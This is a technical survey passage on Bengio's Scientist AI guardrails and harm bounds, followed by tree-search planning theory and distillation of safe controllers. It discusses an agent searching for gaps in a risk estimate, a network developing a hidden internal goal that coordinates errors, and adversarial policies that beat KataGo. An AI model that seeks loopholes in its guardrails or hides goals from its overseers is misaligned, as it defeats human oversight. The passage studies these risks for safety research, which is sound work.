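In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposed that an AI system should keep track of every plausible hypothesis about the world and refuse an action if any of them predicts major harm. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, an action that passes this test is safe. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a theorem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They compare the hypotheses to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The committee's highest risk estimate is never below that expert's, whereas a majority vote may overrule that expert.

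The proof requires the true hypothesis to keep some of its posterior weight. Suppose the slot machine that pays on either 80% or 20% of its pulls is in fact the 80% kind, and each hypothesis has a prior weight of one half. A payout raises the weight of the truth to 0.8, and a miss lowers it to 0.2. The reciprocal of the weight starts at 2 and becomes 1.25 with probability 80% or 5 with probability 20%, so its average is still 2. In general, the expected reciprocal never rises. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, a true hypothesis with prior weight *w* always keeps a weight of at least δ*w*.

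The plausible hypotheses are those that the pessimistic imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda would keep, where α sets how much relative weight a hypothesis needs. If α is below δ*w*, the true hypothesis stays in this set with probability at least 1 − δ, and then the following holds at every time and for every proposed action *x*:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\ \text{true hypothesis})\;\le\;\max_{i\,\in\,\text{plausible set}}P(\text{harm}\mid x,\ i)$$

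A guardrail based on the theorem rejects any action for which the right-hand side exceeds a chosen limit. The theorem does not require independent observations. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues also prove a version that uses only the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. This version holds only after some unknown amount of data.

Both versions require a countable list of hypotheses, an exact posterior, and a positive prior weight on the truth. An example adapted from the paper shows what happens when the truth has no prior weight. Suppose a coin is fair and heads causes harm, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, one that heads comes up 30% of the time and one that it comes up 70% of the time. With α = 0.01 and equal prior weights, the 70% hypothesis drops out of the plausible set once tails leads heads by six, which is certain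 to happen eventually with a fair coin. The guardrail then puts the risk at 30%, although the true risk is 50%.

Each hypothesis must also assign a probability to harm, and the system might learn about harm only from records. Suppose two hypotheses differ only in whether "harm" means actual harm or recorded harm. No data can distinguish them until the records first fail to match what happened. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay in the plausible set until then. If the correct hypothesis counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block even the first attempt to tamper.

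### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a visible list of ten zeros and ones, and all arms share one hidden list of the same length. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both its list and the hidden list have a 1. Rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the average reward of a typical best arm, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent prefers arms with high expected reward, so its goal conflicts with safety. There are only 1,024 possible hidden lists, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. The experiment covered 10,000 episodes of at most 25 pulls each.

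With a prior weight of 1/1,024 on the truth, the theorem gives 95% confidence only if α is below about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as a simpler one that used the posterior's average estimate of the risk, with sometimes more and sometimes fewer explosions.

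For large α, the guardrail's estimate was at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But most of those cases involved the less dangerous actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low.

The limit on the risk of a single action also has to be much stricter than the limit on the risk of a whole episode. At a limit of 10% per action, even a guardrail that knew the hidden list allowed many explosions, because 25 pulls with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one. Keeping the risk for the whole episode below 1% requires a limit of about 0.04% per pull.

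In a realistic system, a network would have to estimate the posterior, and Bengio distinguishes three kinds of error it might make. A designer can measure slightly wrong probabilities and allow for them. If the network treats a false hypothesis as plausible, the guardrail mostly becomes more cautious. The serious danger is that the network misses a plausible hypothesis, because sampling from the network will almost never reveal that hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues list correcting such errors as an open problem. They also ask how to prevent an agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

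### The Predictor and its data

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Predictor, the network at the centre of Scientist AI. The Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns a probability that the statement is true. Its target is the exact posterior over causal models, which are programs that specify how each fact about the world depends on others. A second component, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates their probabilities, and the system averages over several sets of these statements to improve its answer.

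The design is a response to the way developers train chatbots. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, training a model to please its users makes it sensitive to the consequences of its answers, which leads to flattery and may lead to unintended goals. Training it to imitate human text may also give it goals, because the people who wrote the text had goals.

To avoid imitation, the Predictor learns from contextualized data, which separate facts from reports of what somebody said. Direct measurements, outputs of computations and proved statements count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as an utterance, such as "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards". *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat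 the claim, while the Predictor would learn more about the people who make it. For every reported claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for the report. This gives the Predictor practice at estimating whether claims are true, even in fields with few direct measurements.

Bengio and colleagues state requirements for contextualization but give no algorithm that meets them. Someone still has to write a program that sorts a huge collection of text to meet these requirements, and Bengio and colleagues expect it to make occasional errors.

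### Consequence-invariant training

Suppose people ask the Predictor whether a bank will fail. If it answers 90%, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if it answers 5%, the bank survives. A developer who keeps whichever version of the network is most accurate in use may select for networks that push events towards predictable outcomes.

Consequence-invariant training rules this out by requiring that no update, and no choice between saved versions of the network, depend on the effects of deployed predictions. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, because its training includes questions like "how likely is the bank to fail if the published answer is 90%?" Separate code with explicit, inspectable rules then chooses among the answers that would prove correct if published. Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting accurate answers to such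 "what if" questions as an open problem.

The formal definition uses symmetries of the future, which are rearrangements that change neither the past nor the prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if applying such a rearrangement to both the old and the updated network leaves the probability of the update unchanged. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has the corresponding symmetry.

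They illustrate the idea with a number that moves left or right along a line, where the published forecasts influence which way it moves. A predictor with left-right symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because its push at any point must be the opposite of its push at the mirror-image point. But it can steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries apply to a given outcome, which they do not analyse.

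### The guardrail and the safety theorem

Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate the probability *p* of a harm the designers have specified, once assuming the answer is released and once assuming it is not. It then compares the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), of the two estimates. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by at least a set amount, the system gives no answer. For example, an increase in *p* from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the log-odds by about 0.69.

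This guardrail uses an average over hypotheses, like the simpler one in the bandit experiment, so the 2024 bound for the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis does not apply to it. Even an exact average gives a much weaker bound. With probability 1 − δ, the true hypothesis keeps a weight of at least δ*w*, so the true risk is at most the average divided by δ*w*. In the bandit experiment with δ at 5%, this bound is 20,480 times the average.

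The safety theorem instead concerns the probability of training a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a limit chosen by the designers, compared with never answering. This increase covers the whole deployment, and the exact posterior determines its size. Theorem 5.26 then states that at every training step *t*,

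$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous predictors})\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here ν is the distribution of networks that training might have produced by step *t*, depending on its random starting point and other random choices. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins. *C*_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase that share in any band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band before training, and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

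The proof is short. By definition, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most the product of the two terms, so an average of these shares over the bands cannot exceed that product either. Showing that the product is small is harder, and the paper's arguments for this are mainly informal.

The argument that *R*_shell is small applies only to harms that require many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail protects users of a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm requires 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. This restriction matters because an untrained network that answers 50% to every question estimates the same risk with and without its answer, so the guardrail releases everything. Releasing everything is safe only if meaningless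 answers are unlikely to cause the specified harm.

Bengio and colleagues use independence only as an illustration, but the tiny figure depends on it. If a single fault makes a network underrate every risk to mental health, all 10,000 errors occur together, and the share might be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a broad error would tend to move the network into a different loss band. However, *R*_shell is the worst share in any band, so moving the network to another band may not reduce it. A refined bound in the paper's appendix weights each band by the probability that training is in it, which would help if training soon left the bands where such faults are common.

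### What the argument assumes

The theorem does not establish that *C*_bad is small, nor that the Predictor will be accurate. The wider case for the system rests on several further assumptions:

- The network converges to the exact posterior in probability over the queries it will receive. The share of queries with a noticeable error falls to zero, and Bengio and colleagues prove from this that confident errors become rare. At any finite stage, however, some rare queries may still get confident wrong answers. An error on one query in a million could be enough for an agent that searches for gaps in the guardrail.
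- The Predictor interprets statements as people intend. The paper's argument is that a consistent misreading would fit the data badly across paraphrases, translations and measurements. It proposes testing this with pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what somebody said.
- Training is consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues call this a strong requirement that is difficult to certify from black-box behaviour, meaning from the network's answers alone. They believe that designers can build it into the training objective. They suggest a way to keep predictions about the future from influencing beliefs about the past, but have not proved that it satisfies the formal definition.
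- The guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor were exact. Many small increases in risk can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases add, a risk of one in a million becomes about 2%.

The paper also has a fallback argument that does not require *C*_bad to be small. If the network converges and the ideal guardrail is adequate, the added risk comes within the designers' limit as training continues forever. This result is only asymptotic, so it does not bound the added risk after any given finite amount of training.

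### Objections and replies

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an essay about the 2024 bound, objects that realizability rules out the dangerous case by assumption, the case where every hypothesis is wrong. In that case, the bound doesn't give even approximate protection. To check that one of the hypotheses is right, we would have to check that the system's model of the world covers everything relevant to harm, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve.

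The 2024 paper states this assumption and leaves to future work bounds that need only partial explanations of the world. The 2026 paper defends realizability by allowing hypotheses of any length in natural language, mathematics or code, which is enough to express every known scientific model. This makes it more plausible that the ideal posterior includes the true hypothesis, but it also lowers that hypothesis's prior weight. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe, α in the harm bound must be below about 2^−1,000. The plausible set may then include so many pessimistic hypotheses that the guardrail rejects almost everything, as in the bandit experiment. A network of limited size may also fail to represent the true hypothesis.

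Theorem 5.26 does not avoid this problem, because it measures danger by the exact posterior's predictions. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, a network that ignores it can count as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior's predictions reflect the relevant hazards.

Another objection is that dangerous networks may be rare at initialization but not after gradient training, which searches for good predictors instead of drawing them at random. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training routinely finds them. The paper responds by comparing only networks with the same loss. Training favours accuracy, but under consequence-invariance no direct signal favours dangerous networks over harmless ones with equal loss. The gradients might still favour dangerous networks by accident. Bengio and colleagues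 expect this effect to depend on the number of errors needed to cause a harm, not on the vastly larger number of possible queries, but they have not proved it.

The objection is most serious if goal-directed search helps a network predict and the network therefore develops an internal goal. A single mechanism of this kind could coordinate thousands of errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that either the mechanism's reasoning would appear in the Explainer's statements or its errors would raise the loss. But the loss might rise only slightly, since 10,000 wrong answers among a billion equally weighted safety questions are only one in 100,000. The training objective must give safety questions a minimum total weight, and this helps only if the harmful pattern of errors covers a large enough share of those questions. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network might have internal beliefs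 that it cannot express as statements.

Finally, the theorem covers only the Predictor. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that no theorem about training can stop somebody from building an agent around the finished network. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the organization plans agentic extensions, and it excludes deliberate misuse and isolated honest mistakes from the safety case. *AI Safety (2026)* treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection and adds independent verification and operational controls around it.

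### Proposed tests

Bengio and colleagues report no implementation of the Predictor. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with plans to evaluate each component separately.

One proposed experiment would train many networks from independent starting points and search for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands. Finding many dangerous networks would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. The bands that matter most are the hardest to sample at initialization, because random networks almost never have a loss as low as a trained one's. For example, a network that answered at random would answer all 1,000 yes-or-no questions in a set correctly with probability 2^−1,000. The paper suggests using physicists' methods for estimating how many states a system has at each energy level.

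A related test would check whether gradients or other quantities available during training predict which networks in a band are dangerous. If they do, training could favour those networks by accident, and *C*_bad might be large. Researchers could also further train an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective. The proposed design starts from a random network instead, but this experiment could show whether the method makes a model safer or more accurate than ordinary training does.

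## Replacing full planning with sampled tree search

An agent with a good model of the world still has to choose an action, and exact planning usually takes too much computation. Value iteration updates every state, but a system with 100 on-off switches has about 10^30 states. AIXI's planner evaluates every possible future, and the number of futures grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Working systems sample some of these futures and average the results.

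### Sparse sampling

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) proved in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* that a planner can find nearly optimal actions using an amount of computation that does not depend on the number of states. The planner needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. From the current state, it runs the simulator *C* times for each of *k* actions, and it does the same from every state it reaches, down to a depth of *H*. It then works backwards from the deepest states to estimate values. It estimates an action's value as the reward plus the discounted average value of the sampled next states, and a state's value as that of its best action.

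The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of states, for the same reason that a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. A few samples may poorly represent the states an action can lead to, but the planner needs only the average value of those states. The error in the estimated average depends on the number of samples and the range of the values.

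The tree requires about (*kC*)^*H* simulator calls. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and *V* = 1/(1−γ), the following settings keep the total loss below ε:

$$\lambda=\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}{4},\qquad H=\left\lceil\log_\gamma\frac{\lambda}{V}\right\rceil,\qquad C=\frac{V^2}{\lambda^2}\left(2H\ln\frac{kHV^2}{\lambda^2}+\ln\frac1\lambda\right)$$

With two actions, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 10, *H* is 79 and *C* is about 5.5 × 10^10, so the planner needs about 10^872 calls to choose a single action. Kearns and colleagues describe a version that takes fewer samples at deeper levels, where errors matter less. This reduces the number of calls to roughly its square root, or about 10^436.

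These settings are far from tight, but no planner can avoid the exponential dependence on the horizon without further assumptions. In the proof, one reward is hidden at a random leaf of a binary tree, so the planner faces the same problem as an agent at Kosoy's password terminal. With γ = 0.99, a reward 229 steps away keeps a tenth of its value, and a tree of that depth has about 10^69 leaves.

### One iteration of UCT

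Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed an algorithm that spends most of its simulations on promising branches. They named it UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". UCT treats every node of the tree as a row of slot machines, one for each action, where the payout is the total reward of the simulated future. One iteration has four steps:

1. The program moves down the tree from the current state. At each node, it selects the action with the highest sum of average past result and exploration bonus.
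2. When it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node there.
3. It simulates the rest of the future up to the horizon with a simple rule, such as random moves.
4. It updates the averages and visit counts along the path, and returns to the top.

For results on a scale from 0 to 1, the selection rule is

$$a=\arg\max_a\left[\,Q(s,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}\;\right]$$

Here *Q* is the average result of the action, *N*(*s*) counts visits to the node, *N*(*s*,*a*) counts how often the program has chosen the action there, and *c* controls the amount of exploration. Suppose *c* = √2 and, in 100 visits, the program has gone left 90 times with an average of 0.6 and right 10 times with an average of 0.4. The totals are 0.92 for left and 1.36 for right, so it goes right next. When time runs out, the program takes the action at the top of the tree with the highest average.

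Kocsis and Szepesvári prove in their main theorem that the probability of choosing a wrong action falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. In their tests on random game trees, the number of simulations needed to find the right move grew roughly as the square root of the number of leaves. This was about as good as alpha-beta search, a standard exact method for two-player games.

### A tree on which UCT fails

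*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a tree on which UCT takes far longer than trying every leaf. At each of *D* steps, the program chooses whether to leave or continue. With *D* = 20, leaving at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, leaving at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing all 20 times gives 1. Nothing is random, so trying each of the roughly one million leaves once is certain to find the best one.

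UCT tries leaving first at every node. Until it has found the reward of 1, leaving always has a higher average than continuing, by at least 1/*D*, because every reward it has seen further along is smaller. It continues only if the exploration bonus outweighs this difference. If it has visited a node *N* times and continued from there *n* times, this requires

$$\frac1D\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad N\;\ge\;e^{\,n/(2D^2)}$$

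The number of visits to each node is therefore at least exponential in the number of visits to the next one. This bound is weak for small numbers, but UCT also continues along the path from a node only when it has done so less often than it has left the path there, so each node needs at least twice as many visits as the next. With *D* = 20, the node 13 steps before the end needs at least 8,192 visits. Above that node, the exponential bound is the larger of the two. The node before it needs about 28,000 visits, the one before that more than 10^15, and the next a number with more than 800 billion digits. The top of the tree is another four levels up. Ignoring constants, Coquelin and Munos describe the total as a tower of *D* − 1 exponentials.

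The bonus fails because its formula assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, where an average can be wrong only by chance. In this tree, the average for continuing is wrong because UCT has been making poor choices further down. More visits shrink the bonus whether or not those choices have improved, so the sum of average and bonus can fall well below the true value. The logarithm in the bonus grows without limit, so UCT eventually finds the best leaf, consistent with the convergence theorem, but an operator who stopped it after a trillion simulations would see a stable preference for leaving at once.

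Coquelin and Munos also analyse a safer version, whose bonus grows exponentially with the remaining depth. With high probability, its totals never fall below the true values. For *D* = 20, however, the bound on its average loss per simulation falls below 0.1 only after about 3 × 10^19 simulations. It also samples both halves of a tree almost equally for a long time, even if every reward is 0 in one half and 1 in the other. Another of their algorithms discards branches early, but it assumes that nearby leaves have similar values.

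### A polynomial bonus

Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, report that the original convergence proof for UCT is incorrect as stated. It treats the results at a node as though large deviations from their average were exponentially rare. Even for an ordinary row of slot machines, earlier work had shown that the regret of this kind of algorithm has large deviations more often than that. Their repair replaces the logarithm with a power of the visit count:

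$$\text{bonus}\;\propto\;\frac{N(s)^{1/4}}{N(s,a)^{1/2}}$$

At a node with a million visits, the numerator is about 32, compared with 3.7 for the square root of the logarithm, so neglected actions get another try much sooner. For a search of depth *H* that uses an existing estimate of the value at its leaves, Shah and colleagues prove that after *n* simulations

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V_n(s)]-V^*(s)\,\right|\;\le\;\gamma^H\varepsilon_0+O(n^{-1/2})$$

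where ε₀ is the largest error of the leaf estimates in any state. The proof allows random rewards but requires that each action lead to a single, fixed next state. This suits Go and chess but excludes most of the environments in the earlier sections.

The *O* hides a factor that can depend on the depth of the tree. On a tree constructed by Coquelin and Munos, a bonus of the same form still needs a number of simulations that is doubly exponential in the depth. Their argument gives a lower bound of about 1.7 million simulations at a depth of 20 and more than 10^67,000 at a depth of 40, after correcting an error in adding exponents that led them to report 10^156,837 for a depth of 20. A larger constant in front of the bonus would help, and Shah and colleagues choose a separate constant for each level. They prove that suitable constants exist, but an operator can't tell from the rate how many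 simulations are enough.

### Simulated losses cost nothing

UCT takes its selection rule from algorithms that minimize cumulative regret, the total loss over all pulls of a slot machine. A planner loses nothing when a simulated action goes badly, so it needs low simple regret, the expected loss from the one action it finally takes. Tolpin and Shimony (2014), in *Doing Better Than UCT*, point out that once an action is known to be the best, simulating it further is useless. They cite a result that, in many cases, lower cumulative regret means higher simple regret.

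Suppose two actions differ in value by 0.1 and the planner can run a million simulations. UCT keeps testing the action that looks worse, but less and less often. Its simple regret is the value it can expect to lose through its final choice of action. With the usual constant, Tolpin and Shimony's upper bound on this regret is 0.19, even though the planner can lose at most 0.1. A planner that simulates the better-looking action half the time and a random one otherwise has an upper bound below 10^−130. UCT may do much better than its bound suggests.

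Further down the tree, the planner needs accurate values for good play, so it makes sense to sample mostly good actions. Tolpin and Shimony therefore change the rule only for the first action. In tests on artificial trees and a sailing problem, the resulting planners usually beat UCT and were less sensitive to the exploration constant. Domshlak and Feldman also argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for planning one decision at a time. The theory of bounded optimality covers the wider problem of choosing which computations to run.

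### Bounds that a planner can compute

The bounds so far depend on quantities that the planner does not know, such as the true gap between two actions. Mern and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Empirical Error Bounds for Monte Carlo Search*, derive bounds from the simulations themselves, so a program can use them to decide when to stop. If an action has *n* simulated results, the probability that its average exceeds its true value by ε or more is at most

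$$\exp\left(-\frac{n\,\max(0,\ \varepsilon-\zeta)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}\right)+\alpha$$

Here σ̂² is an upper estimate of the variance, correct with probability at least 1 − α, and ζ bounds the error from cutting simulations short. With 1,000 complete simulations, results between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of overrating the action by 0.1 is at most about 3 in a million. But if the simulations stop after ten steps with γ = 0.95, and the estimates at that point may be wrong by 0.2, then ζ is 0.12. This exceeds 0.1, so the bound gives no information, however many simulations the planner runs.

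The bounds held in their experiments but were fairly loose. They also assume that the simulator matches the real environment exactly and that the search converges. A companion bound compares two actions, assuming the agent then follows the search's own policy. On Coquelin and Munos's tree, that policy exits early almost every time, so even a correct comparison of this kind would favour exiting at once.

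### MC-AIXI-CTW

MC-AIXI-CTW, which learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker, is the best-known attempt to approximate AIXI. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaced the mixture over all programs with a mixture over prediction suffix trees. Such a tree predicts the next bit of experience from the last few bits, and uses earlier bits only where they help. For example, a tree might use a single probability whenever the last bit was 1, but one that depends on the bit before it whenever the last bit was 0. If the same recent bits have been followed by a zero *a* times and a one *b* times, the tree predicts a one with probability (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so one zero and three ones give 70%.

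Smaller trees have higher prior weights. If trees can use at most the last three bits, the tree just described takes five bits to encode, so its weight is 1/32. If they can use up to the last ten, averaging over the trees one by one would take on the order of 10^308 operations. Context tree weighting (the CTW in the agent's name), a method from data compression, computes the same average in time proportional to the maximum number of bits allowed. The agent therefore performs exact Bayesian inference and avoids the posterior errors that can ruin Thompson sampling, but it excludes most of AIXI's hypotheses.

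The agent plans with a version of UCT in which the nodes are histories and the mixture is the simulator. During each simulation, the mixture updates on the sampled observations, so the planner can identify actions worth taking for the information they would bring.

Two kinds of guarantee carry over from the ideal agent. The first is the earlier bound on prediction errors, in a form that also covers misspecified learners. If μ is the true environment and *w*_ρ is the prior weight of a hypothesis ρ, the expected total squared prediction error satisfies

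$$\text{total error}\;\le\;\min_{\rho}\left[\ln\frac{1}{w_\rho}+\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\right]$$

The KL term is zero if the true environment is among the hypotheses, but otherwise it can grow forever. For example, suppose an environment produces 100 random bits, repeats them once, and then starts again with 100 new ones. An agent that looks back only 30 bits cannot predict the repeated bits better than chance, however long it runs.

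The second guarantee is that the planner's estimates approach those of exact planning under the agent's model as the number of simulations grows. Veness and colleagues took this result from Kocsis and Szepesvári, whose proof Shah and colleagues later found to be incorrect. The corrected theorem cannot replace the original here, because it excludes environments where the same action can lead to different observations. Neither guarantee covers how much reward the agent earns in a given time.

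### Search guided by a network

In AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, a neural network replaces the random simulations by estimating the value of the position where the search stops. The network also suggests promising moves, and it trains further on the search results. As Shah and colleagues note, the exploration bonus in AlphaGo Zero scales as *N*(*s*)^(1/2)/*N*(*s*,*a*). This resembles their bonus, but their theorem does not cover it.

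These programs also multiply the bonus by the probability that the network gives to the move. Suppose this probability is one in 10,000, the constant in front of the bonus is 1, and the untried move has a provisional value 0.5 below that of the best move so far. The search then needs about 25 million visits to the position before it tries the move once. UCT, by contrast, tries every move at a node before it repeats any.

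Shah and colleagues prove a theorem about search combined with learning, but for a learner that averages the values of nearby states instead of using a network. If *d* numbers describe a state, this learner needs roughly ε^−(*d*+4) samples to bring the error below ε everywhere. For a Go board with 361 points and an error of 0.1, that is roughly 10^365 samples. They also show that any algorithm that must handle every environment of this kind needs at least roughly ε^−(*d*+2) samples, so networks that play Go well must rely on some regularity that the theorem does not assume. A 2018 analysis by Jiang and colleagues is closer to AlphaGo Zero, but it assumes the accuracy of the learned values and policies.

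This assumption can fail even in a program that plays far better than people. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained an attacker against KataGo, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings without playing Go well. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to prevent their capture. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

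More search helped KataGo only partly. The attacker still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo ran a million simulations per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. With so few games, the difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance. Shah and colleagues' theorem does not apply to KataGo, but its error term suggests why search is a weak defence. Go has no discounting, so γ^*H* is 1 at every depth, and searching deeper does not shrink the contribution of the network's largest error to the bound. Search removes such an error only if it goes deep enough to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly.

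*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, alternating between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and replacing KataGo's network with one of a different design. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three versions in 78% to 91% of games. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variants of the ring.

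### What more computation buys

Sampling error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/2), where *n* is the number of simulations, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many simulations. Rare disasters also remain easy to miss, since a planner needs about three million simulations of the same plan to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event at least once.

With discounting, a deeper search also reduces the effect of wrong leaf values, but with γ = 0.99 it must look 459 steps ahead to cut that effect to 1%. More search doesn't correct errors in the simulator. With a faulty model like the one in Lobel and Parr's example, a perfect planner would compute the model's value exactly, but that value would be wrong. A stronger planner can even do worse in the real world than a weaker one, because it is more likely to find the rare plans whose value the model overestimates.

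## Copying a safe teacher into a trained network

A planner that simulates thousands of futures is often too slow to run at every step, so engineers train a network to give its answers directly. In this process, called distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher system. The teacher may also be a controller that has been proved safe, or a team of people and machines that costs too much to consult every time. Designers want the student to keep the teacher's safety, but training only makes the student match the teacher's outputs on average.

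### Average agreement and rare states

A small error rate per step adds up over a long run, and the student that agrees with its teacher more often can still be the more dangerous one, because an average doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose the teacher is a verified controller that decides once a second whether to open a boiler's relief valve, and the pressure requires opening it on one decision in 1,000. A student that never opens the valve agrees with the controller on 99.9% of decisions, and the boiler bursts after about 17 minutes on average. Another student opens the valve whenever the controller does, but also on 1% of the other occasions. It agrees on only 99% of decisions and wastes some steam, but the boiler never bursts.

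If a share *q* of decisions is critical, a student with an overall error rate of ε may be wrong on up to ε/*q* of the critical ones. In the boiler example, the student would have to agree with the teacher on 99.999% of all decisions to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% on the critical ones. Random testing can also miss these errors, since a random sample of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of including no critical ones.

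### Weighting mistakes by their cost

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, judge a student by how much reward its mistakes cost, not by how many it makes. If the student takes action π(*s*) in state *s*, its loss there is

$$\ell(s,\pi)=V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\pi(s))$$

*V\** is the value of following the teacher, and *Q\** is the value of taking the student's action once and following the teacher afterwards. In the paper's example, a row of states has a reward of, say, 300 near the left end and one of 299.5 at the right end. The teacher walks left and then steps down to collect the 300. One student copies every move except the step down and earns nothing. Another walks right, disagreeing with the teacher almost everywhere, and earns 299.5. The second student does better under the loss based on *V\** and *Q\**, though counting disagreements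 would rank the first higher.

Their algorithm, VIPER, uses DAgger's loop, in which the student acts and the teacher labels the states the student reaches. VIPER then resamples these states in proportion to how much reward the worst action in each would lose. From the resampled data it builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state that ends in an action. This weighting is cruder than the loss above. In the row of states, almost every state has an action that forfeits all the reward, so nearly all the weights are equal and the student that earns nothing again looks better. The weights also come from the teacher's reward, so a danger the reward leaves out gets no weight.

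Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for the general method, but the proof does not extend to decision trees. VIPER's assurance comes from checking the finished tree, which is much easier than checking a network. On Atari Pong, it turned a deep Q-network into a tree with 769 nodes that also achieved a perfect score. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. For a given game state, the researchers could compute in under three seconds how much the inputs can change before the tree picks a different action. For a network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on each of four states and ran out of time after an hour on a fifth.

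In a toy version of Pong, the extracted tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in testing. But an automated solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The teacher did not fail from this position, so the copying introduced the error. After the researchers added one more test to the tree, the solver proved in about five seconds that the tree never loses, as long as the ball has a minimum vertical speed.

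The teacher may also lack the desired property. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, both the network and the tree had perfect scores, but neither was stable, meaning that neither brought the pole to rest upright. Getting a stable tree required a different teacher designed for stability. As *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, people cannot follow VIPER's deeper trees by hand, so they have to rely on the verifier.

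### On-policy distillation

Developers can train a language model on the states it reaches by itself, although no small decision tree can reproduce such a model. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the teacher grades each token by the probability it would have given that token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* cites results from the developers of Qwen3, whose model scored 74.4% on a mathematics test after 1,800 GPU hours of this training, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of MiMo and GLM-5 also use the method.

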